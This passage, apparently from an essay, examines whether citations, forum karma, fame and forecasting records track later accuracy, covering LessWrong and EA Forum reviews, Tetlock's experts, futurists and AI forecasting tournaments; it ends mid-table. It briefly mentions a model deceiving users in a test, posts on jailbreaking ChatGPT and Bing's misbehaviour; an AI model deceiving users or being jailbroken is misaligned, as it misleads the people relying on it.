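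SCORE's automated forecasts were less successful. *Innovations in machine assessment of replicability* reports that three AI systems failed to distinguish claims that replicated from those that didn't. SCORE began in 2019, so this result is weak evidence about current models. In a later competition, the Center for Open Science found that automated forecasts separated the two groups better, though the groups' scores still overlapped heavily.

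Expert forecasts are a better guide to replication than most other possible signs of credibility. *Assessments of Credibility in the Social and Behavioral Sciences* reports a median correlation of 0.23 between replication and the various human and machine predictions, and 0.08 between measures of repeatability and the other possible signs.

The original reviewers may not have known everything the traders did, because the traders made their forecasts after publication, and by then experts may have become more suspicious of surprising results. A market also combines many opinions, while a journal usually asks only a few people. Incentives probably matter as well. A trader who backs a shaky finding loses money, but an author can cite one to introduce a paper without losing anything.

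Researchers get little reward for checking findings. *Are Psychology Journals Anti-replication?* cites a study of 100 high-impact journals in which only 1% of published studies were replications, and a survey in which 54% of social science reviewers preferred new findings. Even among highly cited medical studies, *Estimating the replicability of highly cited clinical research (2004–2018)* found a suitable replication for only 24 of 89.

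### Machine learning and AI safety

In machine learning, citations may be a better guide to whether a result replicates. Raff analysed papers whose results he had tried to reproduce, and those he succeeded with got more citations than those he didn't. Papers with released code also got more citations. One likely reason is that machine learning researchers often build on the methods they cite, and a method that doesn't work is no use to them. By contrast, a social scientist can cite a finding for years without relying on it in an experiment.

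This evidence is limited because one person chose many of the papers according to his own interests and tried to reproduce them all himself. Popular methods may also be easier to reproduce because more people have explained them. Other researchers can't easily check his verdicts because he withheld the papers' titles. He worried that people would take his failure to reproduce nearly 100 of them to mean that nobody could, which might distress junior authors. He had also received some heated emails about the work.

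Acceptance at a leading machine learning conference is a weaker signal than it appears. Dougherty and Horne cite an experiment at NeurIPS, one such conference, in which two panels judged the same submissions. The organisers estimated that the decisions were 60% arbitrary, on a scale where perfectly consistent reviewing would score 0% and random decisions would score 78%.

It is unclear how far Raff's result extends to AI safety. It should hold for papers that offer a tool or a training method much as it does in the rest of machine learning, because other researchers will soon discover if the tool or method doesn't work. A paper that reports alarming behaviour in an AI model is probably more like a striking psychology experiment, since people can cite it as a warning without repeating the experiment.

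Sharing code and data would make such papers easier to check. According to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026), analysts who repeated a social science paper's original analysis got at least approximately the same result 91% of the time when they had its data and code, but only 38% of the time when they had to rebuild the dataset from public sources.

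AI safety researchers often disagree about what a result means rather than whether it is real. Two teams can find that a model deceives its users in the same test and still disagree about whether the result applies to more capable systems. Tyner and colleagues similarly warn that an effect in social science can replicate even though the original interpretation of it is wrong.

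## Does forum karma agree with later judgements of the same posts?

Every winter since 2019, LessWrong users have voted again on posts that are at least a year old. EA Forum users did this once, for posts from the forum's first decade. These second votes are one of the few available checks on whether early karma went to the right posts, since an essay about how advanced AI will behave can't be replicated like an experiment.

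### How the reviews work

Each LessWrong review starts near the end of the year after the posts appeared. By then, according to LessWrong, the initial hype has faded and flaws have had time to surface. *The 2023 LessWrong Review* (2024) describes the steps:

1. *Nomination (two weeks).* Anyone whose account is older than the year under review can vote for posts they consider important. Posts with two positive votes go forward.
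2. *Discussion (four weeks).* Users write short reviews, and posts with at least one review go forward.
3. *Final vote (two weeks).* Each voter has 500 points. A vote of 1 costs 1 point, a vote of 4 costs 10 and a vote of 9 costs 45, so strong opinions are expensive.

The top 50 posts go on a "Best of LessWrong" page. In the latest review, which ended in February 2026, 363 people voted, with 4,826 posts from 2024 to choose from, according to *Voting Results for the 2024 Review*.

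The EA Forum copied the format for its Decade Review, which ran from December 2021 to February 2022. Anyone whose account predated December 2021 could vote, and the review covered more than 4,000 posts, nearly all from 2011 to 2020. The launch announcement, *Effective Altruism*, suggests giving 9 to a post that the community should keep building on for years, and −9 to one that has harmed the movement's thinking more than almost any other post. The EA Forum lists no later edition.

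### What the comparisons found

Pace reports in *2018 Review* that only 59 of 430 eligible users voted in the first LessWrong review, which covered posts from 2018. In the discussion of the results, *Bounty offered for Analysis of the Results*, one user calculated a correlation of 0.355 between the karma of the 75 posts and their review scores. The correlation was 0.425 without one post, "Affordance Widths", which had a review score of about −140, apparently because voters disliked its author. Using each post's place in the ranking instead of its review score gave a correlation of 0.46.

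The link seemed to hold up to about 150 karma and then weaken. One reader took this as weak evidence of a cascade. A developer pointed out that everybody's votes counted at full strength until June 2018, which could also have inflated the karma of the most popular posts. The same pattern could appear even if karma were equally informative throughout, because few posts had more than 150 karma and a correlation usually looks weaker within a narrow range.

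In *2019 Review* (2021), Habryka writes that the LessWrong team saw "little correlation" between karma and review votes in each of the first two years. He gives no figure for the second year, and the first year's correlation was stronger than "little" suggests. Habryka regards the disagreement as a good sign, since a review that reproduced the karma ranking would add no information. But random noise in the review votes would also produce disagreement. Each post in the 2018 review had only about 10 to 20 voters, and one person used 465 of their 500 points to give a single post −30. If half the variation in review scores were noise, a true correlation of 0.5 would be measured as about 0.35.

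A comparison using later reviews would probably be less noisy, because turnout rose to 238 voters in *Voting Results for the 2021 Review* and 408 in *Voting Results for the 2023 Review*, but the results posts for the 2022, 2023 and 2024 reviews don't compare votes with karma.

The figure for the Decade Review comes from *Karma Police* (2022), in which the EA Forum user Nathan Young compared the review's top 150 posts with the top 371 by karma, adjusted for the forum's growth. More than half of the 150 weren't on the karma list, so Young gave each missing post a karma rank of 1,000. The two rankings then had a correlation of 0.47.

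Young acknowledges that this method is crude. The missing posts' true ranks could have been anything from 372 to several thousand, and a different guess would have produced a different correlation. The correlation of 0.47 mostly reflects whether a post was on the karma list at all. Young also started from the review's winners, so the correlation leaves out posts that earned a lot of karma and then did badly in the review.

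If karma were unrelated to the review, about 14 of the 150 posts would have been on the karma list by chance. If just under half were on it, that is about five times as many. But some of that karma may have come from the review itself, because Young collected the data in the months after the forum had announced the winners and given them prizes. Repeating the comparison now would have the same problem, since the totals in the EA Forum's *Winners of the First Decade Review* include votes from people who found the posts through that list.

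Another EA Forum user compared the karma of eight posts with estimates of their research value by Nuño Sempere, a researcher who had assessed winners of the forum's monthly prize. The correlation was 0.4, but chance alone would produce one at least this strong about 30% of the time (p = 0.3).

| Later judgement | Posts | Correlation with karma | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|
| LessWrong's 2018 review | 75 | 0.355 | 0.14 to 0.54 |
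| The same, without "Affordance Widths" | 74 | 0.425 | 0.22 to 0.60 |
| EA Forum's Decade Review | 150 | 0.47 | Unclear, because over half the karma ranks are invented |
| Sempere's estimates of research value | 8 | 0.4 | −0.42 to 0.86 |

The last figure is compatible with almost any result, so the similarity of these figures is less impressive than it looks. If karma and later scores both followed a bell curve, correlations from 0.355 to 0.47 would mean that the post with more karma also scored higher later in about 62–66% of pairs of posts.

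Karma also compresses large differences in value. The user who compared the eight posts fitted a line to the data, which predicted that "an excellent blog post" would get less than four karma more than a merely good one. It predicted 475 karma for a particularly valuable paper that the user thought deserved something like 10,000. A line fitted to eight posts is very uncertain, but the compression is plausible because a reader who thinks one post is a thousand times as valuable as another can still give it only one strong vote.

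### Why popular posts are a poor test

All of these comparisons used posts that had already done well in some way. In the 2018 review, 75 of about 1,700 posts reached the vote. Suppose that karma and lasting value had a correlation of 0.7 across all 1,700, and that the posts in the vote were the top 4% by karma. If both were normally distributed, the correlation among those posts would be only about 0.34, almost exactly what users found. A weak correlation among the best-known posts is therefore compatible with karma being good at separating them from the rest, though the real selection was messier and this example doesn't show that the true figure is 0.7.

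One user counted 4,244 posts from 2024, of which 364 had reached 100 karma. (LessWrong's later total is 4,826, but the difference doesn't affect the argument.) With about 50 places available, at most about 14% of the posts that reached 100 karma can get one. Most popular posts will therefore miss out, however well karma predicts later judgements.

Posts with less than 100 karma can also win, and it isn't clear how many did. If ten of the 50 winners were below that threshold, then about one in nine of the 364 posts with at least 100 karma won, compared with one in 390 of the others. In that case, a reader who wants to find lasting posts should start with the popular ones, but the threshold alone doesn't help them choose among those 364.

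Selection can even make high karma look like a bad sign. An AI safety researcher who often writes on LessWrong remarked that the karma of his own posts seems mildly anticorrelated with how good and important they are. He added that high karma still isn't a bad sign, because the pattern comes from a selection effect, like the one at a journal that rejects only papers that are both dull and unreliable.

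Suppose a writer has 100 ideas for posts. Half are important and half are crowd-pleasing, and the two traits are unrelated, so 25 ideas are both, 25 are only important, 25 are only crowd-pleasing, and 25 are neither. The writer drops the 25 that are neither and writes up the other 75. Of the 50 crowd-pleasing posts, only half are important. The other 25 posts are all important, because the writer dropped every idea that had neither trait.

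For two yes-or-no traits, the correlation is:

(both × neither − only the first × only the second) / √(product of the four totals)

The four totals are the numbers of posts with and without each trait. Among the 75 posts, the correlation is (25 × 0 − 25 × 25) / √(50 × 25 × 50 × 25) = −625 / 1,250 = −0.5. Among the original 100 ideas, it was zero. If he publishes all 100 but nobody notices the 25 with neither trait, the correlation among the posts people notice is also −0.5.

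The effect can also hide a real positive relationship. Suppose 35 of the 100 ideas have both traits, 35 have neither, and 15 have each trait alone. The correlation is 0.4 across all 100 ideas but −0.3 among the 65 he writes up. He presumably also publishes some ideas with neither trait, which would weaken the negative correlation.

LessWrong's reviews probably have a weaker version of this problem. A post with 300 karma can get nominated just because many people saw it, while a post with 20 karma needs somebody to remember it as valuable. The low-karma posts in the final vote are therefore unusually good for their karma, which reduces the correlation.

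### Posts that win karma and then fade

LessWrong now runs prediction markets on the reviews, announced in kave's *Announcing 'The LeastWrong' and review winner post pages* (2024). When a post reaches 100 karma, a bot opens a market on Manifold, a play-money site, on whether the post will make the top 50. Each market starts at 14%, the average chance, and many stay there because nobody trades on them. An untouched price therefore gives no information about the particular post.

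One trader made a hobby of betting against posts that seemed certain to miss out. At 14%, such a bet costs 86 units of play money and pays 100 if the post fails. His targets among the 2024 posts included:

- a popular appeal for donations to the organisation that runs LessWrong;
- notices of the deaths of the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the novelist Vernor Vinge;
- April Fools' jokes;
- the results of the community's annual survey, which he had written up himself;
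- a list of 45 research project ideas, which he thought was good but useful only to the right reader.

These were only the trader's predictions, but they make sense because people upvote an obituary to express sympathy and have no reason to nominate it two years later. Such posts would widen the gap between karma and review scores even if nobody had misjudged them.

The trader also thought that posts about specific AI developments rarely last, and the review results partly support him. In *Voting Results for the 2022 Review* (2024), "Jailbreaking ChatGPT on Release Day" came 148th out of 161, and LessWrong's announcement of agreement voting came 154th. A post about the misbehaviour of Microsoft's Bing chatbot came 65th in the 2023 review. But a post on the implications of Chinchilla, a language model that changed views on how much training data such models need, came 24th in the 2022 review,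 and Yudkowsky's *Time* article came sixth in the 2023 review. Posts about news can evidently last if readers still care about the argument.

The EA Forum's team has a more general explanation, that karma overrates posts on which everyone can have an opinion. The ten highest-karma posts of 2022 were all about the effective altruism community, although community posts received less than a third of all karma. Specialists in animal welfare and in forecasting read different technical posts, but both groups read and vote on community posts. The team compares a post about a flaw in randomised trials, which gets a few thoughtful comments, with a complaint about the forum's font, which gets hundreds of votes.

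This follows from adding up votes. If 100 readers can follow a technical post and 60 of them upvote it, it gets 60 points. If 1,000 readers can follow the post about the font and 100 upvote it, it gets 100 points, even though the share who upvoted it is much smaller. The team worried that authors would take the difference as a sign of what the community values and choose their subjects accordingly.

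Some users didn't see this as a problem. One argued that high karma is a good sign that a general reader will find a post interesting and accessible, and that good posts with low karma are more common than bad posts with high karma. On that view, readers shouldn't hold a low score against a post.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, is less confident about high scores. In *rohinmshah's Shortform*, he writes that once or twice a month he sees a fairly highly upvoted post whose reasoning is clearly wrong, in a way the author could have noticed using what they already knew. When he explains the mistake in a comment, the post's karma sometimes starts to fall. He takes this as a sign that voters had missed the mistake rather than ignored it because they liked the conclusion. Shah doesn't say how many popular posts he reads, so his remark doesn't give an error rate. He also comments on only some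 of the mistakes he finds, so other posts keep karma they would probably have lost if he had explained their mistakes.

### The same voters, twice

A review is a much weaker test than a replication because many of the people voting in it also voted on the posts originally. Only users with at least 1,000 karma could vote in LessWrong's first review, and they were probably among the most active original voters. Since the 2023 review, the site has multiplied each person's review vote by the weight of their strong vote, which is as high as 14 for a few users. If people with a lot of karma share a blind spot, it will affect both a post's karma and its review score.

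The sites also remind people of their earlier opinions. The Decade Review gave users a list of the posts they had already upvoted and recommended it as "a good way to find things to vote on". LessWrong's nomination page shows users the posts they have voted on, commented on or read. This saves time, but second opinions would be more independent if the sites hid the first ones.

People can also vote only on posts they have read. In the 2018 review, by one user's count, about 71% of votes were neutral, and positive votes outnumbered negative ones by nearly five to one. A post's score therefore depends heavily on how many voters have read it. Karma keeps posts on the front page, where more people read them, so it can raise later scores even if it is unrelated to quality.

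These three problems tend to raise the correlation, while noise and the selection of popular posts lower it. Nobody has measured the size of any of these effects, so the true relationship between karma and lasting value could be stronger or weaker than the observed correlation.

In the 2019 review, users with at least 1,000 karma chose much the same top 50 as the full electorate. But 61 of the 88 voters had that much karma, so the two groups were mostly the same people, and their agreement is only weak evidence that giving high-karma users heavier votes makes little difference. The choice of voters mattered more in the 2018 review. When the team counted only Alignment Forum users, a technical post called "Are Minimal Circuits Daemon Free?" rose into the top ten.

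### Valuable is not the same as true

Voters in the reviews judge which posts were valuable, and a post can be valuable without being right. In LessWrong's 2022 review, Yudkowsky's "AGI Ruin", a list of reasons to expect AI to kill everyone, came first. "Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer", a reply by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, came third. The two posts contradict each other on important points, so they can't both be entirely right. It makes sense to honour both for contributing to the debate, but their high scores don't help a reader decide which to believe.

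The Decade Review's scale mixes truth with importance even more directly. A score of −1 means that a post is "misleading, slightly harmful, or exceedingly unimportant", so a false post and a trivial one could get the same score. *Results from the First Decade Review* (2022) lists 14 winning posts, including a moving account of the eradication of smallpox and an essay on why people fail to feel the size of large numbers. Matthew Barnett's early warning about the coronavirus outbreak in Wuhan did not win, although the forum gave him a prize for his later review of the post. Barnett was right when few people on respectable forums were predicting anything big, but by 2022 everybody knew about the pandemic, so the warning was no longer useful to readers.

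Voters may also undervalue a correct warning that comes without a solution. "Thoughts on Human Models", which argued that it may be dangerous for AI systems to model people, did poorly in the 2019 review, though one commenter considered it one of the five or so most important AI safety posts on the site in five years. Scott Garrabrant, who co-wrote it, thought the main problem was that the post offered no viable alternative.

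LessWrong planned to ask separately which posts were useful and which were "epistemically sound", but its first review used a single vote. Afterwards, a team member worried that the review had felt more like ranking posts by prestige than by truth or usefulness. Their example was "Affordance Widths", which they thought was basically true. It would probably not have scored −140 if voters hadn't known who wrote it. The organisers had hidden authors' names in that review, but regular readers still knew who had written the post. The team has since stopped hiding names.

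The written reviews sometimes come closer to checking accuracy than the votes do. Kit Harris, who worked on grants to reduce nuclear risk, spent about two days comparing Luisa Rodriguez's posts on nuclear war with his own rough models. Her estimates were concrete enough for reviewers to find the main errors in the original version of one post, and she corrected them. A few people similarly spot-checked factual claims in LessWrong's 2019 review. Such checking is hard work. In early 2026, the LessWrong team asked for more of it in *Deeper Reviews for the Top 15 of the 2024 Review* because the leading posts weren't getting enough scrutiny. The team also noted that people disagree about what counts as an error.

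The rules can discourage criticism too. A post needs only one written review to reach LessWrong's final vote, and a negative review counts, so someone who thinks a post is bad may do better to say nothing and let it drop out. A user pointed this out in the discussion of *Are we full of bullshit?* (2025), the announcement of the latest review. LessWrong does reward criticism by showing well-received reviews next to the winning posts on its "Best of" page.

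In the same discussion, another user proposed an "anti-review" to find posts that were once popular and turned out to be false or hopelessly confused. Someone replied with a suggestion to look for posts with high karma and poor review results. That would produce a list quickly, but the list would include an obituary and an April Fools' joke as well as a mistaken theory of AI, so someone would still have to work out which posts were wrong.

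## Fame and forecasting accuracy outside AI

Political and economic forecasting is a good place to check whether well-known people are right more often, because a forecast about an election or an inflation rate can be compared with what happened. Votes on a LessWrong post are opinions, so they can't provide the same check. Philip Tetlock spent almost 20 years collecting political and economic forecasts for his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*.

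### Tetlock's political experts

*Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance* (Gardner and Tetlock, 2011) describes a study of about 280 economists, political scientists, intelligence analysts and journalists whose work involved some forecasting. They took part anonymously and made about 28,000 predictions. The Journal of Accountancy gives the total as 82,361, probably because most questions had three possible outcomes and each outcome got its own probability.

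In a typical question, experts divided ten points among three outcomes for a country's government debt, which could stay within a certain range, rise above it or fall below it. Tetlock scored their calibration and their discrimination, which rewards high probabilities for things that happen and low ones for things that don't. He compared their scores with those of an imaginary chimp that gives every outcome a one-in-three chance.

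Collins explains in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* that the experts did only slightly better than random guessing, although they typically had a doctorate and 12 years of experience. Simple rules, such as predicting that recent trends would continue, did better than most of them, and formal statistical models did better still. The experts were also overconfident. In *Social Psychologist Dr. Philip Tetlock on the Predictive Errors of Political Experts*, Tetlock told the podcast host Van Nuys (2005) that events they called 90% likely happened about 70% of the time, and events they called 70% likely happened about half the time. Specialists on Russia predicted events in South Africa about as well as specialists on South Africa did.

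The economist Bryan Caplan thinks the comparison with random guessing was unfair to the experts. The questions were hard, and the possible answers were all sensible, so a random guess could never be as absurd as predicting that an economy would grow by a million per cent. Collins accepts this but points out that the experts also lost to the simple rules, which are a fairer comparison. However, the experts had nothing at stake and may have answered many questions without much thought.

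Experts did much better than a group of Berkeley undergraduates, a finding that summaries of the book often leave out. In 80,000 Hours' *Phil Tetlock on predicting catastrophes, why keep your politics secret*, Tetlock calls it "a somewhat dangerous misreading" to use his results as a reason to ignore experts altogether.

The better forecasters differed from the rest in how they thought, not in their politics or qualifications. Borrowing terms from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, Tetlock called forecasters hedgehogs if they knew one big thing and applied it everywhere, and foxes if they combined many small pieces of knowledge and often changed their minds. Foxes did better than random guessing and sometimes better than simple forecasting rules, while hedgehogs did worse than both.

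When events surprised them, foxes changed their beliefs by 59% of the amount Bayes' rule required, and hedgehogs by 19%. If a surprise should have lowered someone's estimate from 80% to 40%, a typical fox would have ended up at about 56% and a typical hedgehog at about 72%. Hedgehogs also made excuses, saying they had nearly been right or the event was still coming, but hardly anyone offered the same excuses for their opponents.

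In one exercise, foxes gave less consistent probabilities than other experts. Tetlock asked some experts whether Canada would break up, then asked for the probabilities of many detailed scenarios covering the same question. Each expert's probabilities should have added up to 1, but the average total was 1.58, and the foxes' was 2.09. Even after the foxes adjusted their numbers to add up to 1, their forecasts were no better than the hedgehogs'.

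### The better-known experts

Menand writes in *Everybody's an Expert*, a review for the New Yorker, that Tetlock found "experts in demand" were more overconfident than their obscure colleagues. The Journal of Accountancy goes further, reporting that specialists the media sought out made worse forecasts. These claims differ because an overconfident expert can still score better overall than a cautious one if she is much better at telling likely events from unlikely ones.

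Neither account gives the size of the effect or explains how Tetlock measured fame. Tetlock was cautious when he spoke to Van Nuys, saying only that he had "some measures of fame" and that hedgehogs seemed "somewhat more famous". Even if the correlation between fame and accuracy were −0.2, the more famous of two experts would still be more accurate about 44% of the time. A reader would therefore gain little by ignoring famous experts, though preferring them would not help.

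The comparison also included only people who already worked as experts. If people can get such work by being either well informed or good on television, famous experts could look less accurate because of the same selection effect that can make a writer's most popular posts look the least important.

Tetlock says journalists choose hedgehogs because they are more entertaining. He asked Van Nuys to imagine two experts in 1992, one predicting that the Saudi government would survive the next ten years and the other predicting revolution and a terrible war. The second makes better television, though the first was right. He says in Knowledge at Wharton's *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'* that the right strategy for an expert who wants media attention is "to be strident".

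This is plausible, but fame could also make people overconfident, and Tetlock's comparison can't separate the two. The economist Robin Hanson, replying to Gardner and Tetlock, gives some evidence that audiences don't care much about accuracy. A reporter told him that a large media firm had abandoned a project to collect pundits' track records, supposedly because readers weren't interested. Hanson thinks people follow pundits partly to be associated with someone impressive, and a hedgehog with a clear philosophy is easier to identify with.

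Another economist, John Cochrane, defends hedgehogs. He distinguishes forecasts of what will happen from forecasts of what a policy would change, and argues that a few firm principles work better for the second kind. His main example is Milton Friedman, who argued in 1968 that continued inflation would not keep unemployment down. But Cochrane picked Friedman knowing that Friedman had been right, and other hedgehogs were just as sure of different principles.

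A group of hedgehogs can still forecast well if they disagree. The hedgehogs' average forecast was about as accurate as the foxes' and beat 95% of individual hedgehogs, because their extreme errors partly cancelled out. Their errors wouldn't cancel out this way in a community whose hedgehogs all had the same big idea.

### Whether listeners punish confident mistakes

Pundits would have a reason to be careful if listeners stopped trusting people who were confident and wrong. In *Cheap talk and credibility*, Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013) tested whether listeners do this by asking 184 people to guess strangers' weights from head-and-shoulders photographs. Each participant had a fictional adviser who had supposedly seen the whole body. Some advisers were about 95% confident and others about 30%. For the first five photographs, half the advisers were always right and half always wrong, and participants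 learned the true weight after each one.

Confidence made accurate advisers more credible, but participants gave low credibility ratings to advisers who were confident and wrong. In a second study, where information about the advisers' accuracy was either unavailable or cost money, confident advisers were more persuasive whether or not they were accurate. Participants were also less interested in buying an adviser's record if the adviser sounded confident.

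Experiments about witnesses to a car accident also suggest that people can judge calibration when they have the evidence. MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney found that a witness's credibility depended on whether their confidence was justified, not on confidence or accuracy alone.

Feedback doesn't fully solve the problem, though. In *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making* (Zonca, Giampino and colleagues, 2026), 89 people judged which way dots were moving on a screen, with advice from seven artificial advisers that differed in accuracy and in how well their confidence matched it. Participants saw the right answer every time and adapted to each adviser, but they still missed much of the accuracy they could have gained. They gave their own judgement too much weight and didn't consistently apply what they knew about an adviser to individual decisions. Telling them the adviser's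 strengths and weaknesses in advance didn't remove these errors.

Readers of a ten-year forecast are in the same position as the people in Sah and colleagues' second study, because they won't get feedback for years. *The Persuasive Power of Knowledge* argues that confidence should matter most for questions of judgement where good arguments are hard to put into words. Many forecasts about new technology probably involve questions of this kind.

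Experts may hide what they know even when everyone will eventually see the outcome. *Reputational cheap talk* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2006) shows mathematically that an expert who wants to look well informed usually has a reason not to report their evidence truthfully. Suppose everyone thinks an event is 80% likely, but an expert has private evidence, of a kind that is right three times in four, that it won't happen. By Bayes' rule, the expert should now think the event is 57% likely. If the audience will remember only whether the expert's prediction was correct, it is safer to predict the event like everybody else and not mention the contrary evidence. Under a Brier score, the expert would instead do best on average by saying 57%.

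### Forecasters chosen for their scores

Tetlock's book helped persuade American intelligence officials to measure forecasting accuracy, as he recounts in Edge's *How to Win at Forecasting*. In 2011, the intelligence community's research agency, IARPA, started a tournament in which five teams competed to predict political and economic events. Tetlock's team, the Good Judgment Project, began with 2,400 volunteers and tested different ways of making and combining forecasts. The volunteers who did best became known as superforecasters.

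Luck alone would put some people at the top of any forecasting ranking, so a better test of skill is whether the same people stay there. Tetlock and Gardner's *Superforecasting* (2015) reports that about 70% of superforecasters were still in the top 2% the following year. If the ranking were pure luck, only 2% would have been. Across all forecasters, the correlation between one year's results and the next's was about 0.65, which means that the better of two forecasters in one year would also do better the next year about 73% of the time. The organisers put superforecasters in teams together, which probably helped them stay at the top, but a good record was clearly a useful guide to later accuracy.

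Superforecasters are moderately more accurate than ordinary people. Harford gives scores from ForecastBench, a project that compares human and AI forecasters, on a scale where 100 is perfect and always saying 50% earns 50. A typical superforecaster scores 68.9 and an ordinary person 62.8, equivalent to Brier scores of about 0.10 and 0.14.

The well-known claim that superforecasters beat intelligence analysts with access to secret information by 30% comes from a 2013 newspaper column by David Ignatius, who attributed it to a participant in the Good Judgment Project. Gavin Leech and Misha Yagudin of the consultancy Arb Research disputed the claim in a 2022 review. The published evidence compared the project's best method of combining forecasts with an internal prediction market for analysts. The project's forecasts were more accurate, partly because its method worked better than a market with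 little trading. When the project's volunteers also used a prediction market, they did about as well as the analysts. The result is therefore better evidence about how to combine forecasts than about whether superforecasters are better than analysts.

Most of the tournament's questions were also about events less than a year away, so it couldn't show whether superforecasters are good at predicting slow technological change, or at answering questions where nobody agrees on what to measure.

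### How accurate famous futurists have been

Few forecasts that look decades ahead can be checked yet, so the main evidence comes from writers of the last century. *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, by Holden Karnofsky, responds to the objection that nobody can predict the distant future well enough for arguments about advanced AI to matter. Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), asked Arb Research to score predictions from the non-fiction of Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. He chose them because they were famous for their science fiction, so their fame didn't depend on having been right.

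The table shows their predictions for 30 or more years ahead. Karnofsky's percentages leave out predictions that were ambiguous or nearly right, and the last column counts these as wrong.

| Writer | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous or near miss | Karnofsky's percentage | Percentage if unclear cases count as wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% |
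| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% |

Karnofsky was impressed by Asimov, who predicted in 1964 that by 2014 people would use phone screens to read documents and look at photographs. Karnofsky thought Heinlein was unserious. Only one of the 17 difficult Heinlein predictions that Arb could score was right.

For *futurist predictions*, the software engineer Dan Luu started with Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists, most of whom were famous for their predictions. He put the inventor Ray Kurzweil's accuracy at 7%, compared with the 86% Kurzweil claims for himself. He put the physicist Michio Kaku's at 3% and the business speaker Patrick Dixon's at 10%.

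The two lists contain different people, so they can't show that people famous for their predictions tend to be bad at predicting. Luu does explain how a bad forecaster could become famous for predictions. A futurist who makes 500 predictions and gets 20 right can advertise the 20, and almost nobody will check the rest.

Luu and Karnofsky also disagree about Kurzweil, whose record Karnofsky calls somewhere between "mediocre" and "fine". Both discuss the same set of ratings, in which volunteers graded 105 of Kurzweil's 1999 predictions about 2019 from 1 (true) to 5 (false). Karnofsky counts "weakly true" predictions as hits, and even then the misses outnumber them by almost three to one. Luu counts anything short of "true" as false. *dan luu on futurist predictions*, a reply on LessWrong, reanalysed the ratings after removing volunteers who had skipped many questions:

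| A prediction counts as true if | Number out of 105 |
|---|---|
| its average rating is below 1.5 | 3 |
| its median rating is 1 | 6 |
| its average rating is below 2 | 8 |
| its most common rating is 1 | 14 |

Kurzweil's accuracy could therefore be 3% or 13%, depending on how much influence a few dissenting volunteers have. Another objection in the reply is to treating all misses alike. If someone in 1960 predicted an unlikely event for 2010 and it happened in 2011, they were wrong, but much less wrong than someone who predicted an event for 1965 that still hasn't happened.

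Luu distrusts these ratings partly because they came mostly from LessWrong readers, who he thinks often upvote obviously wrong comments. LessWrong users tracked down his example, a comment about why so few cars have six doors. It had five upvotes, and some of those users thought it might be right.

Luu's stronger criticism is that Arb marked as correct some statements that only raised a possibility, such as one that computers "may well" help people to be creative. Luu would not have scored this statement, because nothing could have proved it wrong. However, his rule excludes people who admitted they were unsure and keeps those who claimed to be certain. Probabilities would have solved this problem, but none of these futurists gave them.

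The percentage of predictions someone got right also means little without knowing how difficult the predictions were. Caplan has won all 23 of his public bets, according to Luu, mostly by betting against people who had made rash claims. Luu points out that somebody who bets this way will never predict a big change until it is already very likely. Karnofsky had Arb rate difficulty for this reason, but the raters already knew what had happened, which may have made correct predictions seem more obvious than they were.

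People also disagree about whether to judge futurists by how often they were right or by how sure they sounded. About 45% of the forecasts in *The Year 2000*, a famous 1967 book by Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener, were accurate. Luke Muehlhauser, a colleague of Karnofsky's, called Kahn and Wiener grossly overconfident because he read them as claiming 90–95% certainty. Karnofsky replied that being right 45% of the time about interesting questions is still useful. Both can be correct, and a reader could take such writers' ideas seriously while ignoring how certain they sound.

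Luu thinks the best predictors knew their subjects in depth, whereas Tetlock's experts did no better in their own fields. The questions may explain the difference, since it is probably easier to tell whether a technology will keep improving than whether a government will fall. But Luu chose his successful examples from memory, so he was more likely to pick people who had been right. One example was Microsoft's leaders in the 1990s, who foresaw how important web browsers would become. A decade later, the company's leaders had equally good information, but its chief executive, Steve Ballmer, said there was "no chance" that the iPhone would win a significant share of the market.

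## Forecasting tournaments on AI

The famous experts Tetlock studied forecast wars, elections and economies. Fame might be a better guide to accuracy in AI, a young technical field where some of the best-known people build the technology. Since 2022, several projects have collected precise forecasts of AI progress from specialists, superforecasters and people worried about AI risk. Enough questions have resolved to show which groups forecast more accurately, and one project also ranks some well-known people by name.

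### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 people to forecast threats to humanity from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. About half were superforecasters, and the rest were domain experts, who work on one of these threats professionally. (*Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* counts 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, while other accounts give 89 and 80, but the difference is too small to matter.)

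Participants first made forecasts alone, then debated them in groups made up of either superforecasters or experts, according to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023). The organisers then merged each group of superforecasters with a group of experts for another round of debate. Participants had incentives to forecast accurately and to write arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate. They typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament.

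The experts and superforecasters hardly changed each other's minds. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that the experts were more pessimistic, especially about the long-run threat from AI. They suspect that people looked for evidence to support their existing views, and did so more freely when a forecast was too distant for them to be embarrassed by being wrong. As evidence, they note that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years. A more charitable explanation is that these forecasters expected AI to be harmless until it became much more capable, which would be consistent with both sets of forecasts.

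By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that, on these questions, superforecasters and experts answering in their own fields were almost equally accurate. The best and worst groups differed by 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. With a gap that small, a random member of the better group would beat a random member of the worse one only about 55% of the time.

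Both groups did far better than educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. But individual participants failed to beat two simple formulas, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. These formulas were hard to beat because many questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the median still didn't beat the formula that extended the trend.

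On AI, the two groups were further apart. The table shows how much probability each gave to what actually happened.

| AI question | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
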